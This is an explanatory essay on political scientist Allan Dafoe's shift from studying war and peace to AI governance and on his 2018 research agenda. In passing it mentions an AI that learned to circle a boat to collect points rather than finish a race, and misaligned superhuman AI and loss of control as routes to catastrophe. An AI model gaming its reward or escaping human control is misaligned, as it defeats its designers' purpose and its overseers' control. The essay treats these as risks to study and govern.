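# Allan Dafoe's move from the study of war and peace to AI governance, 2016–2018

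## Dafoe's research on technology, war and peace before 2016

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who studied the causes of war and peace before turning in 2016 to how societies should govern advanced artificial intelligence. By 2018 he directed a research group on that question at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and he has since moved to Google DeepMind. He helped build the field of AI governance, which covers the norms, policies, institutions and laws by which people make decisions about AI, and the study of how to make them good.

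In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe divided his earlier academic work into three strands: technological determinism, great-power politics and peace, and causal inference, the study of when data can show that one thing causes another. He began a doctorate at Cornell, in a department that studied technology and society, and finished one in political science at Berkeley in 2012. By 2016 he was an assistant professor at Yale. His own list of selected publications includes nothing on AI from before 2016.

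The thesis that Dafoe submitted at Berkeley is about reputation and war. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, took determinism to be the subject of Dafoe's thesis in the early 2010s, but the thesis on technology that Dafoe mentions in their conversation was presumably earlier work.

### Technology and competition

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than people choose. Lewis Mumford wrote of a "Machine" that people merely serve, and Jacques Ellul of *la technique*, a logic of efficiency that dictates the choices people believe they are making. A later generation of sociologists and historians rejected such abstractions. They studied particular inventions closely and found people with rival aims and many dead ends. The bicycle, for example, might have ended up looking quite different. This approach is called social constructivism, and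 Cornell was one of its centres.

Dafoe came to Cornell wanting to explain large patterns, such as the steady growth in the energy that civilisations use. He said in 2025 that the department had told him the question itself was a mistake and that nobody serious held the determinist view. This is only his side of an old disagreement, but his publication list confirms that he worked among constructivists. It includes a 2006 conference paper he co-wrote with Trevor Pinch, one of the founders of the approach.

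In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe reviewed the 20 works that Google Scholar ranked highest for the phrase "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals, 60 in all. He argued that scholars mostly use the term as a criticism, to dismiss claims without testing them. He proposed that determinists and their critics could both be right at different scales. Someone who studies a design office for a year will see people making choices, while someone who compares societies over a thousand years will see them converge on similar tools and institutions.

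In the interview he explained this with a story about waves. One group of scientists studies waves made by wind and another studies waves made by thrown stones, and both laugh at a colleague who has noticed that the sea rises when the Moon is overhead. The pattern is real, but the colleague has no mechanism to explain it. Dafoe grants that a missing mechanism is a weakness, and the 2015 article gives military and economic competition as the mechanism.

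In this mechanism, any group may ignore a new technology, but if one adopts it and gains wealth or military strength, its neighbours come under pressure to do the same. Those that refuse risk losing their resources to the group that adopted it. After enough rounds, only ways of living that can withstand this competition remain, even if nobody wanted that outcome. 80,000 Hours recorded Dafoe's reply to historians who say that technology merely opens a door: "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

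Dafoe's example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, restored a feudal order with the samurai at the top. According to Dafoe, they gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until the craft died out. That is too strong, since farmers went on using guns against animals, but Japan did stop keeping up with European weapons. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships to open the country to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted him to stop firing. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. Japan had made a real choice about technology and kept to it for two centuries, but only while stronger powers left it alone.

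Dafoe chose the Japanese case because it illustrates the theory well. He says few cases are so clear, because most societies feel the pressure early and adapt before any warship appears. That makes the theory hard to test. If a government modernises its army out of fear, a constructivist can attribute the decision to its leaders' ideology, and Dafoe concedes that this is a methodological problem. Wiblin added that Japan was an island, and that a kingdom on the Asian steppe would never have had two centuries of isolation. This fits the theory rather well, since people should have more room to choose where competition is weak.

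Dafoe has continued to make this argument, including in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), an article he wrote with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel on competitive pressure, technology and the internal structure of states. In 2025 he added that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, which could weaken the constraint, though he thinks fear of falling behind a rival still motivates governments.

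### The democratic peace

If competition between states drives so much of history, it matters whether some states can stop competing by force. The best evidence that they can is the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other, though they readily fight other kinds of state. Researchers usually test this on pairs of states year by year, asking whether two democracies are less likely to clash than other pairs after controlling for factors such as distance and military power. Some explain the finding by culture, arguing that democracies carry abroad their habit of settling quarrels by bargaining. Others point to institutions, since leaders who answer to voters and legislatures find it harder to start a war.

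Democracy's effect on peace is hard to isolate statistically because democracies also tend to be rich and to trade with each other, and for much of the twentieth century they tended to share an enemy. Any of these might be the real cause of the peace between them. In 2007 the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that the cause was capitalism. When he added measures of economic development and open markets to the analysis, the apparent effect of democracy vanished.

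Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, traced the disappearance of the democratic peace in Gartzke's results to choices in the analysis. The sample was missing observations that involved certain communist countries or fell before 1966. These gaps can distort the result, because the test depends on comparing democracies with other kinds of state across a range of conditions. Gartzke had also controlled for region. Democracies cluster in a few parts of the world, so a variable for "Western Europe" can account for some of the peace that the analysis is meant to explain. Dafoe also objected to how Gartzke had specified the controls for time. He concluded that the democratic peace was still among the most robust findings in the study of international relations.

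Two years later he answered another round of critics with John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who had done much of the earlier statistical work on the subject. Some of these critics offered rival explanations, and others thought the effect was weakening. According to PoliSciData's *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, a summary of the 2013 paper, the three set out criteria for judging challenges to a well-established regularity. They found that the democratic peace still held after they corrected mistakes in the data and in the imputation, which fills gaps in a dataset with estimates. Economic figures are often missing for poor or closed countries, so faulty estimates can easily make an effect of democracy look like an effect of the economy, or the reverse.

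Both papers defend an association between democracy and peace without proving that democracy causes the peace, and Dafoe continued to treat the cause as an open question. In 2014 he and Nina Kelsey examined one way capitalism might contribute, by letting governments signal their intentions through markets.

### Reputation and war

States have no authority above them to enforce their agreements, which creates two problems that recur throughout this literature. The first is the commitment problem, in which two sides would gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. For example, two rivals might both be better off with armies half the size, but neither cuts because each fears that the other will promise to cut and then stop early. The second is the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they arm too. If a state buys missiles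 purely to deter an attack, its neighbour cannot tell what they are for and buys its own, leaving the first state less safe than before.

Beliefs alone can cause this. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe observed that a state has reason to worry about a rival's behaviour if it thinks the rival regards a technology as strategic, whatever the state's own view of the technology. He included both ideas in his 2018 research agenda on AI.

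A government that expects to deal with others again has a reason to keep its promises and carry out its threats, because failing to do so would damage its credibility. But concern for reputation can also push leaders into war over small stakes. *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (Dafoe, 2012) begins with Pericles, who urged the Athenians to reject a minor Spartan demand, arguing that giving way would invite a larger one. Dafoe wrote that he had yet to find a war in which concern for reputation did not appear to play a major role.

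This is hard to show with data. Nobody can observe a reputation directly, and leaders have reasons to misstate their motives. There is also a selection effect. If everyone knows a leader never backs down, timid opponents stay away and only stubborn ones remain, so a strong reputation may look useless in the disputes that do occur.

Dafoe and Devin Caughey, then a fellow doctoral student at Berkeley, used differences in how American presidents were raised as a source of variation that had little to do with the disputes themselves. Psychologists had shown that white Southerners react more strongly to insults than other Americans do, a mark of what researchers call a culture of honor. About a third of presidents grew up in that culture. Because all presidents led the same country, comparing them avoids many of the differences that confound comparisons between nations.

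In *Honor and War* (2016), Dafoe and Caughey modelled honor as a loss that a leader suffers by backing down once a dispute has put reputation at stake. From this they predicted that, in disputes that had already become militarised, the United States would use force more often, stay in longer and win more often under Southern presidents. They reported all three effects. Disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average and were three times more likely to end in an American victory. The published study covers 1816 to 2010, with 36 presidents, 11 of them Southern, and 215 disputes between the United States and a single opponent, according to ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force*.

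Alongside the statistics, the article compares John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, two Democrats who faced much the same adversaries within a few years of each other. Kennedy avoided war over Soviet missiles in Cuba and stayed out of Laos. Johnson, a Texan, sent a huge force to Vietnam and intervened in the Dominican Republic.

The main doubt is that there are only eleven Southern presidents. There may be hundreds of disputes, but those under the same president are hardly independent of each other. Chicago Policy Review's *Lyndon B. Johnson and John F. Kennedy* made this objection and added that presidents respond to so many pressures at once that it is hard to isolate the effect of where they grew up.

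The authors designed their test around this problem. They repeatedly shuffled the labels "Southern" and "non-Southern" among the presidents and counted how often chance alone produced gaps as large as the real ones. In the 2012 version, which Dafoe included in his thesis and which uses a slightly smaller set of 192 two-country disputes, the three results together gave a probability of 0.030. The authors then repeated the test in 96 variants. They changed which presidents counted as Southern and which disputes to include, and they matched each Southerner with a similar non-Southerner on such things as era, party and recent wars. The median probability across the variants was 0.067, so at least half of them missed the usual threshold of 0.05. For the two-country disputes, which fit the theory best, the probabilities ranged from 0.015 to 0.153. The evidence clearly leans toward the theory, but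 it is weaker than "twice as likely" and "three times more likely" suggest.

Being Southern may also just indicate that a president minded fighting less. Dafoe and Caughey replied that such presidents would have entered more disputes, but Southerners and non-Southerners entered them at the same rate, about 1.6 a year. Their reply is fair but not decisive, because a president who was more willing to fight might have deterred rivals from provoking him.

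In another test in the thesis, which does not depend on the eleven men, Dafoe compared leaders from many countries with themselves, early and late in their time in office. A new leader has more reason to build a reputation, because others know little about him and he has more years to benefit from it. As expected, disputes early in a leader's tenure involved more force, lasted longer and ended in victory more often. Because leaders also change in other ways over time, Dafoe checked several rival explanations, but none predicted all the results.

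### Causal inference

Both the dispute with Gartzke and the study of presidents concern how easily a statistical result can depend on an analyst's choices. In his thesis, Dafoe thanked Jasjeet Sekhon, a member of his committee, for teaching him "the many, many ways that observational causal inference can fail". In much of his own statistical work, he tries to rely on fewer assumptions. The study of presidents combined its three predictions into a single test, using a technique that was new to political science. Dafoe, Caughey and Jason Seawright later published a general account of the technique, which is suited to theories that make several predictions when there is too little data to settle any one of them.

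Dafoe also argued in *Science Deserves Better* (2014) that scholars should share complete replication files, the data and code others need to rerun and check an analysis. In 2015 he won a Leamer-Rosenthal Prize for open social science.

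## Why he turned to AI in 2016

Dafoe was interested in AI long before he studied war. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published in May 2018, he traced the interest to his undergraduate years and a graph in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The graph plots the growth of computing power and projects it far into the future. A second axis compares that power with living things, from a dragonfly to a primate, a human and finally all humans together. Dafoe considers the comparison "hugely problematic", and he thought at the time that Kurzweil was too optimistic about how advanced AI would affect society. But he was convinced that very powerful computers would probably arrive within a hundred years.

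He hoped to study this at Cornell, but Cornell turned out to be the wrong place. When he moved to political science, he first meant to work on AI and jobs, but great-power war "distracted" him, and he planned to return to AI once he had tenure. In the meantime he often brought AI up with friends. He would finish by telling them not to worry, because machines were still worse than humans at Go, a two-player board game with fixed rules and no hidden information. He reasoned that if machines could not win at something so well defined, they would not soon write better poems than people or lead countries.

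### AlphaGo and the decision

In January 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, a program that had beaten a professional Go player. Most AI researchers had expected machines to need close to another decade to beat some of the best players, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016). The South Korean champion Lee Sedol predicted in February that he would beat AlphaGo by a near-landslide, but in March he lost four of their five games.

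Dafoe compared AlphaGo to a canary in a coal mine that "keeled over and died". He decided he could not wait for tenure and contacted Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of machines that far outperform people. By this account, Dafoe had believed for years that AI was important enough to work on, and AlphaGo changed his estimate of how much time was left.

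He said this in retrospect. The interview seems to date from late 2017, since he had just given a talk in London and mentions "2017 AI" and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented that October. People often remember a gradual change of mind as a single moment, so records from 2016 are a useful check on his account.

Other sources support the order of events in Dafoe's account. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, reports a survey of AI researchers that Dafoe collaborated on. Respondents answered it in May and June 2016, within months of Lee's defeat at Go, and Dafoe published an article on the risks of AI that November. He also started before he had tenure, since CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the notice for a talk he gave at Stanford, lists him as an assistant professor at Yale in January 2018. But neither the survey nor the article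 gives Go as his reason for working on AI, so the evidence for his motive is his own account.

He wrote the November article with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. They were answering the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had asked his colleagues when superintelligence would arrive. About two-thirds chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few of them saw AI as a threat. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years", but he was worried about AI.

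Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that a danger can deserve work even if it is decades away, as with climate change. They also noted that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data and said that time would settle the rest.

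This argument that somebody should work on the risks of AI would have been just as good before AlphaGo. Dafoe began in 2016 instead of after tenure because his view of the timing had changed.

### From the largest wars to extinction

Dafoe set out a fuller case in 2017 at EA Global in Boston, a conference for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He began with his old field, asking which wars a research group should study if it wanted to reduce the harm from war. The two world wars account for most of the deaths in the historical data he showed, though smaller wars, such as the civil war then under way in Syria, are more common. Some of his colleagues thought that wars between great powers were a thing of the past, but even a very small chance of another world war could matter more than all the small wars put together.

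Suppose, for example, that each class of war kills ten times as many people as the class below it and is a fifth as common.

| Deaths in each war | Number of wars | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 625 | 6.25 million |
| 100,000 | 125 | 12.5 million |
| 1 million | 25 | 25 million |
| 10 million | 5 | 50 million |
| 100 million | 1 | 100 million |

Each larger class of war causes twice as many deaths in total as the class below it, and a single war out of 781 causes just over half of all the deaths. Statisticians call this a heavy-tailed distribution. Anyone who studied only typical wars would miss most of the harm.

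The result depends on how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. If each class were a twentieth as common as the one below, the total would halve at each step and small wars would matter most. Dafoe believed that the real pattern was heavy-tailed and that, on all but extremely conservative assumptions, most of the expected harm comes from wars that would kill a billion people or more. He acknowledged that no such war has happened. His estimate extends the pattern to wars much larger than the Second World War, and there is no way to check that it holds there.

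He then included people not yet born. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10,000 trillion lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion would then save 1,000 lives on average (10,000 trillion divided by ten trillion).

Many people distrust this kind of reasoning because a large enough stake can make almost any project look worthwhile. Nobody can measure a one-in-ten-trillion change in the risk of extinction, or even tell whether a given project raises or lowers that risk. Dafoe warned in the 2018 interview that merely talking about an AI arms race could help start one. He told the Boston audience that the numbers "aren't meant to be taken too seriously" and called them "thinking heuristics".

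If the risk from AI is a few per cent, the case for working on it does not depend on such tiny probabilities. Lowering a risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 7.5 million lives on average, counting only the people alive in 2017. A field of research might reasonably hope to achieve that. But this version of the argument needs some evidence that the risk is that large, and Dafoe turned to the survey for it.

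### What AI researchers expected

Grace and colleagues had invited 1,634 researchers who published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The main question was when the world would have "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the combined forecast, this had a 10% chance of happening within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by about 2061. Respondents disagreed widely. Those who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had done so in North America.

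The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. Some respondents instead estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 122 years. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the answers should have been close. The gap was even wider for the next 20 years. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent gave a 10% chance for all tasks and a 0.01% chance for all jobs in that period.

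Respondents also estimated how high-level machine intelligence would affect humanity in the long run, assuming it would exist at some point. The median probability was 20% for an "extremely good" outcome, 25% for a good one and 5% for one that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Dafoe told the Boston audience that it was unusual for an industry to say its own work carried a 5% chance of human extinction.

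His paraphrase goes a little beyond the survey, which mentioned extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome and drew most of its respondents from universities. Still, it seems to have been close to what AI researchers think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

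One listener asked why people should build advanced AI at all, given a 5% chance of extinction. Dafoe pointed to the benefits, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and said that stopping was politically infeasible. He did not explain why it was infeasible, but the answer fits his earlier view that competition limits people's choices about technology.

Dafoe treated the survey with caution, saying in the 2018 interview that AI researchers are experts at building AI and not necessarily at forecasting it. He inferred from their answers a roughly 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years and 30% within 25, which he thought was enough to take the possibility seriously. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for an audience at NIPS, he wrote that "uncertainty does not imply futility" and warned against being too sure either that a development will happen or that it will not.

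That is sensible advice, and his conclusion would hold even if the forecasts were off by a fairly large amount. But if the 0.01% answer was right, there was little reason to hurry, and Dafoe could have waited for tenure.

### Go as a warning sign

The same survey included predictions about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Levermore (2023) checked them in early 2023 and judged that ten had become feasible, compared with about nine implied by the experts' forecasts. He gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21, where 0 is perfect, which is close to the 0.25 earned by answering "50%" to everything. Levermore considered the score fairly good, and his method of rounding probably made it look worse.

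He also found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. This counts against Dafoe's use of Go. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself by 2016, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. A computer can practise like that when the rules are fixed and each game has a clear winner. Poetry has no fixed rules or clear winners, and the language models that later wrote poems learned mainly from an enormous amount of human writing. Computers did not need to beat people at Go before they could write poems, so the years when machines kept losing had given Dafoe less reason to feel reassured than he thought.

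He later drew a better lesson from AlphaGo, saying in the 2018 interview that the win had surprised people because DeepMind had put more talent and money into Go than outsiders realised, not necessarily because of a technical breakthrough. The same could happen elsewhere. He cited Frostbite, an Atari game that AI systems could barely play until the middle of 2015. Someone extending the trend might have expected them to match humans between 2050 and 2100, but they did so by the end of 2015.

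He also described the text on the internet as a store of knowledge for a future machine that could make sense of it, which is much closer to how language models came about. Because training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, he thought whoever built the first human-level system might be able to run millions of copies at once.

Kurzweil's graph was arguably a better guide to AI progress than Go. In Boston, Dafoe added four recent data points to it and found that computing power was still roughly on the curve. Much of the later progress in language models came from training larger models with more computing power and data, and the gains were regular enough for researchers to forecast. In 2025 Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that these regularities, known as scaling laws, were "our generation's Moore's law", comparing them to the steady growth in the number of transistors on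 a chip. But he could not use the graph to predict when computers would gain any particular ability, and in 2016 he needed a reason to act that year.

### The forecasts since 2016

Expert forecasts of timing changed little for several years and then moved sharply earlier. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts gave a 50% chance that a machine able to do most jobs as well as a typical person would exist by around 2040 to 2050. Later surveys used stricter definitions. Their 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Grace and colleagues (2024) report that it was still 2060 in 2022 and then fell to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

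The experts seem to have been following events more than anticipating them, most clearly in mathematics. In 2016 they expected that AI would need about 43 years to prove theorems worthy of the best journals. By 2023 they expected it to need 22 years, and 27 to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. One of those, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved using AI three years later, in November 2026.

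Dafoe warned that AI researchers are not forecasters, so it may be useful to ask people who are. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the views of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. They gave a 13% chance that, by 2070, AI could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as much. That may still prove reasonable, but it looks low after the progress of 2026.

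The event at the centre of the 2016 survey has not happened, because machines cannot yet do every task better and more cheaply than people. In Boston, Dafoe made a looser forecast that "big things" would happen with machine intelligence at some point between 2020 or 2025 and 2080. AI in late 2026 seems to meet that description, near the start of the period, but the forecast was hard to get wrong because "big things" is vague and the window is more than half a century long.

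The notice for Dafoe's Stanford talk in January 2018 included a forecast that is easier to test. It said experts expected AI to have superhuman abilities in strategically important areas within four decades. His NIPS slides listed mathematics and cybersecurity among the most likely areas for early breakthroughs, because AI would advance first where data was plentiful, problems were narrow or a computer could simulate the task. Within nine years, AI was solving mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve.

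## What the 2018 research agenda argued

By July 2017 Dafoe had drafted a guide to the questions he thought the new field should answer. His *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* reached version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He warned readers that it could feel like a "firehose" of questions, and he declined to rank them because he wanted people to specialise in different problems.

Dafoe defined the AI governance problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions that would lead people to develop and use advanced AI for good. AI safety is about how engineers build the systems. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions belongs to safety, while governance affects whether a lab has time to test that method before a rival releases its own model.

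Dafoe focused on transformative AI, meaning advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He wanted the definition to exclude routine reorganisation of industries without requiring a new industrial revolution, since the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

### Four ways to catastrophe

To show why the work was urgent, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that in a year's time a leading lab sees a breakthrough coming. With a major effort, it could build AI with superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in areas such as hacking, persuasion, strategy or AI research itself. Nobody would know which abilities would come first, how they would combine or how hard it would be to make them safe. The lab and its government would have two years at most to settle on a plan, and arms treaties have often taken longer.

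He named four sources of catastrophe:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** Rulers could use lie detection, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons to hold power indefinitely. Dictators have historically needed soldiers who were willing to fire on a crowd, and autonomous weapons would remove that check.
- **Great-power war.** A state that expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless might attack while it still can. AI could also speed up a crisis until leaders lose control of it.
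- **Misaligned AI.** People could build broadly superhuman systems whose aims conflict with human values, which could lead to extinction.
- **Values eroded by competition.** Even without a war or an accident, everyone might have to keep giving up what they care about in order to keep up with rivals.

The last of these applies Dafoe's earlier explanation of technological determinism to the future. He feared that advanced AI might put everyone under the kind of pressure that Perry's steamships put on Japan. The danger of preventive war is also an idea from his old field. It is a commitment problem, because a rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

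Dafoe's 2018 agenda left open whether building superintelligence soon would lead to loss of control by default. He set out a range of views on how hard safety would be, from "easy", where it adds 1–10% to the cost of development, to "hard or near impossible", where it costs more than the development itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, treats loss of control as the default result and lists it as one of the main risks, along with misuse and great-power war.

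Dafoe was more confident about institutions, writing that the right ones were plausibly close to "necessary and sufficient" for dealing with all four risks. This is a very strong claim because, if superintelligence is nearly impossible to build safely, good institutions would be enough only if they could stop everyone from building it.

### Three clusters of research

Dafoe divided the field into three clusters and compared them to building a city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, which limit what anyone can build. AI politics is like the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses, who may all end up worse off if they cannot cooperate. Ideal governance is like the master plan they might agree on.

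On the technical landscape, Dafoe first asked whether AI would gain many abilities at once. If so, researchers would waste their time working out which would come first. He illustrated one way such simultaneous gains could happen with a formula in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs, such as computing power, data and algorithms. If computing power and data are at 1 and algorithms are at 0, progress is 0, and one algorithmic discovery could suddenly raise it to 1.

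He also distinguished accidents, which come from a particular system, from systemic risks, which come from how competing people and states respond to AI. In one accident, an AI learned to drive a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Even if every system worked as designed, AI could make nuclear war more likely by changing the military balance faster than governments can adapt.

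In the agenda, AI politics covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security. Dafoe expected AI to increase inequality, partly because an AI service costs a lot to develop but very little to supply to each extra customer, so a few firms can take most of a market. Countries without such firms might then subsidise their own, a policy he called AI nationalism. Public pressure could also force a government to change its policy. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the launch of Sputnik in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration did not want a space race. But public alarm at the launch changed American technology policy within months.

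### Why a race lowers caution

Dafoe defines a technology race by the large gains competitors get from being ahead. These gains give them a reason to sacrifice other things for speed, including safety, transparency and democracy. Two labs that each need six more months of testing would face the same commitment problem that states face over their armies. If both labs wait, neither falls behind, but a lab that waits alone may lose the lead.

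Dafoe described races at several levels in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast recorded as the agenda was coming out. He said researchers want to publish first, companies want to capture markets, and governments want tax revenue and military strength. He called this "the global issue of our era".

Competition does not always make people careless. An airline that crashes its planes, for example, loses customers. One view Dafoe described was that a few AI accidents would lead to lawsuits and regulation that made companies careful. He noted that this would happen only if recoverable accidents came before an unrecoverable one.

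He was also unsure which races are most dangerous. He thought it plausible that the danger grows as the leader's margin shrinks, but he cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. If close races are the most dangerous, leading labs have a reason to keep their methods secret, even though secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check their work.

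### When rivals might cooperate

The agenda contains six conjectures about when states will cooperate on transformative AI. Anyone who studies arms control would recognise them.

| Condition that favours cooperation | Dafoe's view of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in a deal | Could be favourable, if they come to see an unrestricted race as an existential risk |
| They otherwise trust each other | Fairly favourable, since China and the West cooperated more than rivals in other arms races |
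| They agree on what a deal should require | Unfavourable |
| Compliance is easy to check, quickly and in public | Unfavourable, though new technology might help |
| Neither side risks much if the other cheats | Unfavourable, though new technology might help |
| Neither side has much else to gain by cheating | Unfavourable |

AI did badly on four of the six. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a data centre training a dangerous system looks much like one doing ordinary work from outside. The risk from cheating depends partly on "breakout time", how long a cheat needs to gain a decisive advantage. It also depends on whether attack or defence is easier, because a state with strong defences is in less danger if it misjudges its rival.

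### The offence-defence balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. Military theorists often treat that balance as a fixed feature of an era's technology. Their first example was a ground invasion. A small army cannot cover a long border, so an attacker can mass its troops at a weak point. If both armies grow, the attacker can at first send more troops through the gaps, but eventually the defender fills the gaps and the attacker loses this advantage.

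They found the same pattern in the search for zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws and the two sides search independently, each finding one flaw per unit of effort. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds and fixes D, the attacker will have, on average, A × (N − D) / N usable flaws left.

The table applies their two models to cases where both sides invest equally. The border has ten points of attack, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. The program has ten flaws.

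| Investment by each side | Troops that break through | Zero days for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe called this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They described conditions that are sufficient, though not strictly necessary, to produce it: the attacker can exploit gaps at first, the defender can eventually cover every weak point, and full cover defeats the attack. Missile defence probably never reaches full cover, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they filled the sky. If each interceptor stops half the missiles it meets, five missiles get through when each side fires ten, and fifty get through when each side fires a hundred. Drone swarms might follow the invasion pattern, since drones can coordinate and hover in place.

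The result is useful because AI makes it easier to do more of the same thing. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, argued that such changes in quantity are easier to predict than new kinds of weapon. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had tilted the balance towards defence. But the model cannot be used to predict when the turning point will come, and they considered the short-term effect of automated bug-hunting ambiguous. If both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which would help the defender from the start.

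The model also assumes that a defender who finds a flaw has dealt with it. If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, a defender may know about nearly all of them and still be exposed.

In the agenda, Dafoe wrote that technology favouring defence generally makes a world of several powers more stable. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later paper he co-wrote, complicates this. In its model, states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then have to spend heavily on deterrence and any wars are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and cheap, so a small shift from there towards defence could leave states worse off.

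### Four kinds of international body

Dafoe proposed four models for an international body, in increasing order of power:

1. A safety agency that sets standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance.
2. A body that also checks compliance and authorises states to punish violations, like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency.
3. A body strong enough to enforce the rules itself.
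4. A body that controls the technology itself, with a monopoly on developing strategically important AI outside the control of any great power.

Dafoe thought the safety agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The body with a monopoly follows the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American proposal for an Atomic Development Authority that would control the dangerous parts of nuclear technology. The United States took a version of the proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, where it failed. Dafoe told the *Journal of International Affairs* that researchers should learn from such failures, but warned that AI involves different countries, more private companies and broader interests.

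Dafoe acknowledged in the agenda that an authority strong enough to prevent an AI catastrophe might also be strong enough to become a tyranny, and he described security and autonomy as principles in tension. Safety might require "extensive surveillance of AI projects", but surveillance is also a tool of robust totalitarianism. Dafoe suggested that cryptography might let inspectors look for violations without seeing everything else, though this would not determine who controls the inspectors.

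These problems belong to ideal governance, which Dafoe admitted was the least developed cluster in both the agenda and the wider field of AI governance. His best argument for starting early was that people may agree more readily before they know who will win. A company might promise today to share enormous future profits because it thinks it is unlikely to earn them, but it would have much more to lose by promising this once it had the money.

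### Extreme risks and present harms

The agenda's preface states a "focus on extreme risks", which some critics think takes attention away from harm AI is already doing. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, objected that effective altruism was driving AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious, but objects to the outsized attention to superintelligence when existing models need urgent governance.

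Dafoe argued for studying risks before opportunities because risks are often more urgent, markets are less likely to deal with them, and people tend to mind losses more than they value gains. But he put extreme risks ahead of moderate ones because his intended readers, including many effective altruists, already did. He added that extreme risks were not necessarily likely, or even the most important. His explanation was candid, but it gave other readers little reason to share the priority. Elsewhere in the agenda, he suggested less modestly that AI may be the most important global issue of the century.

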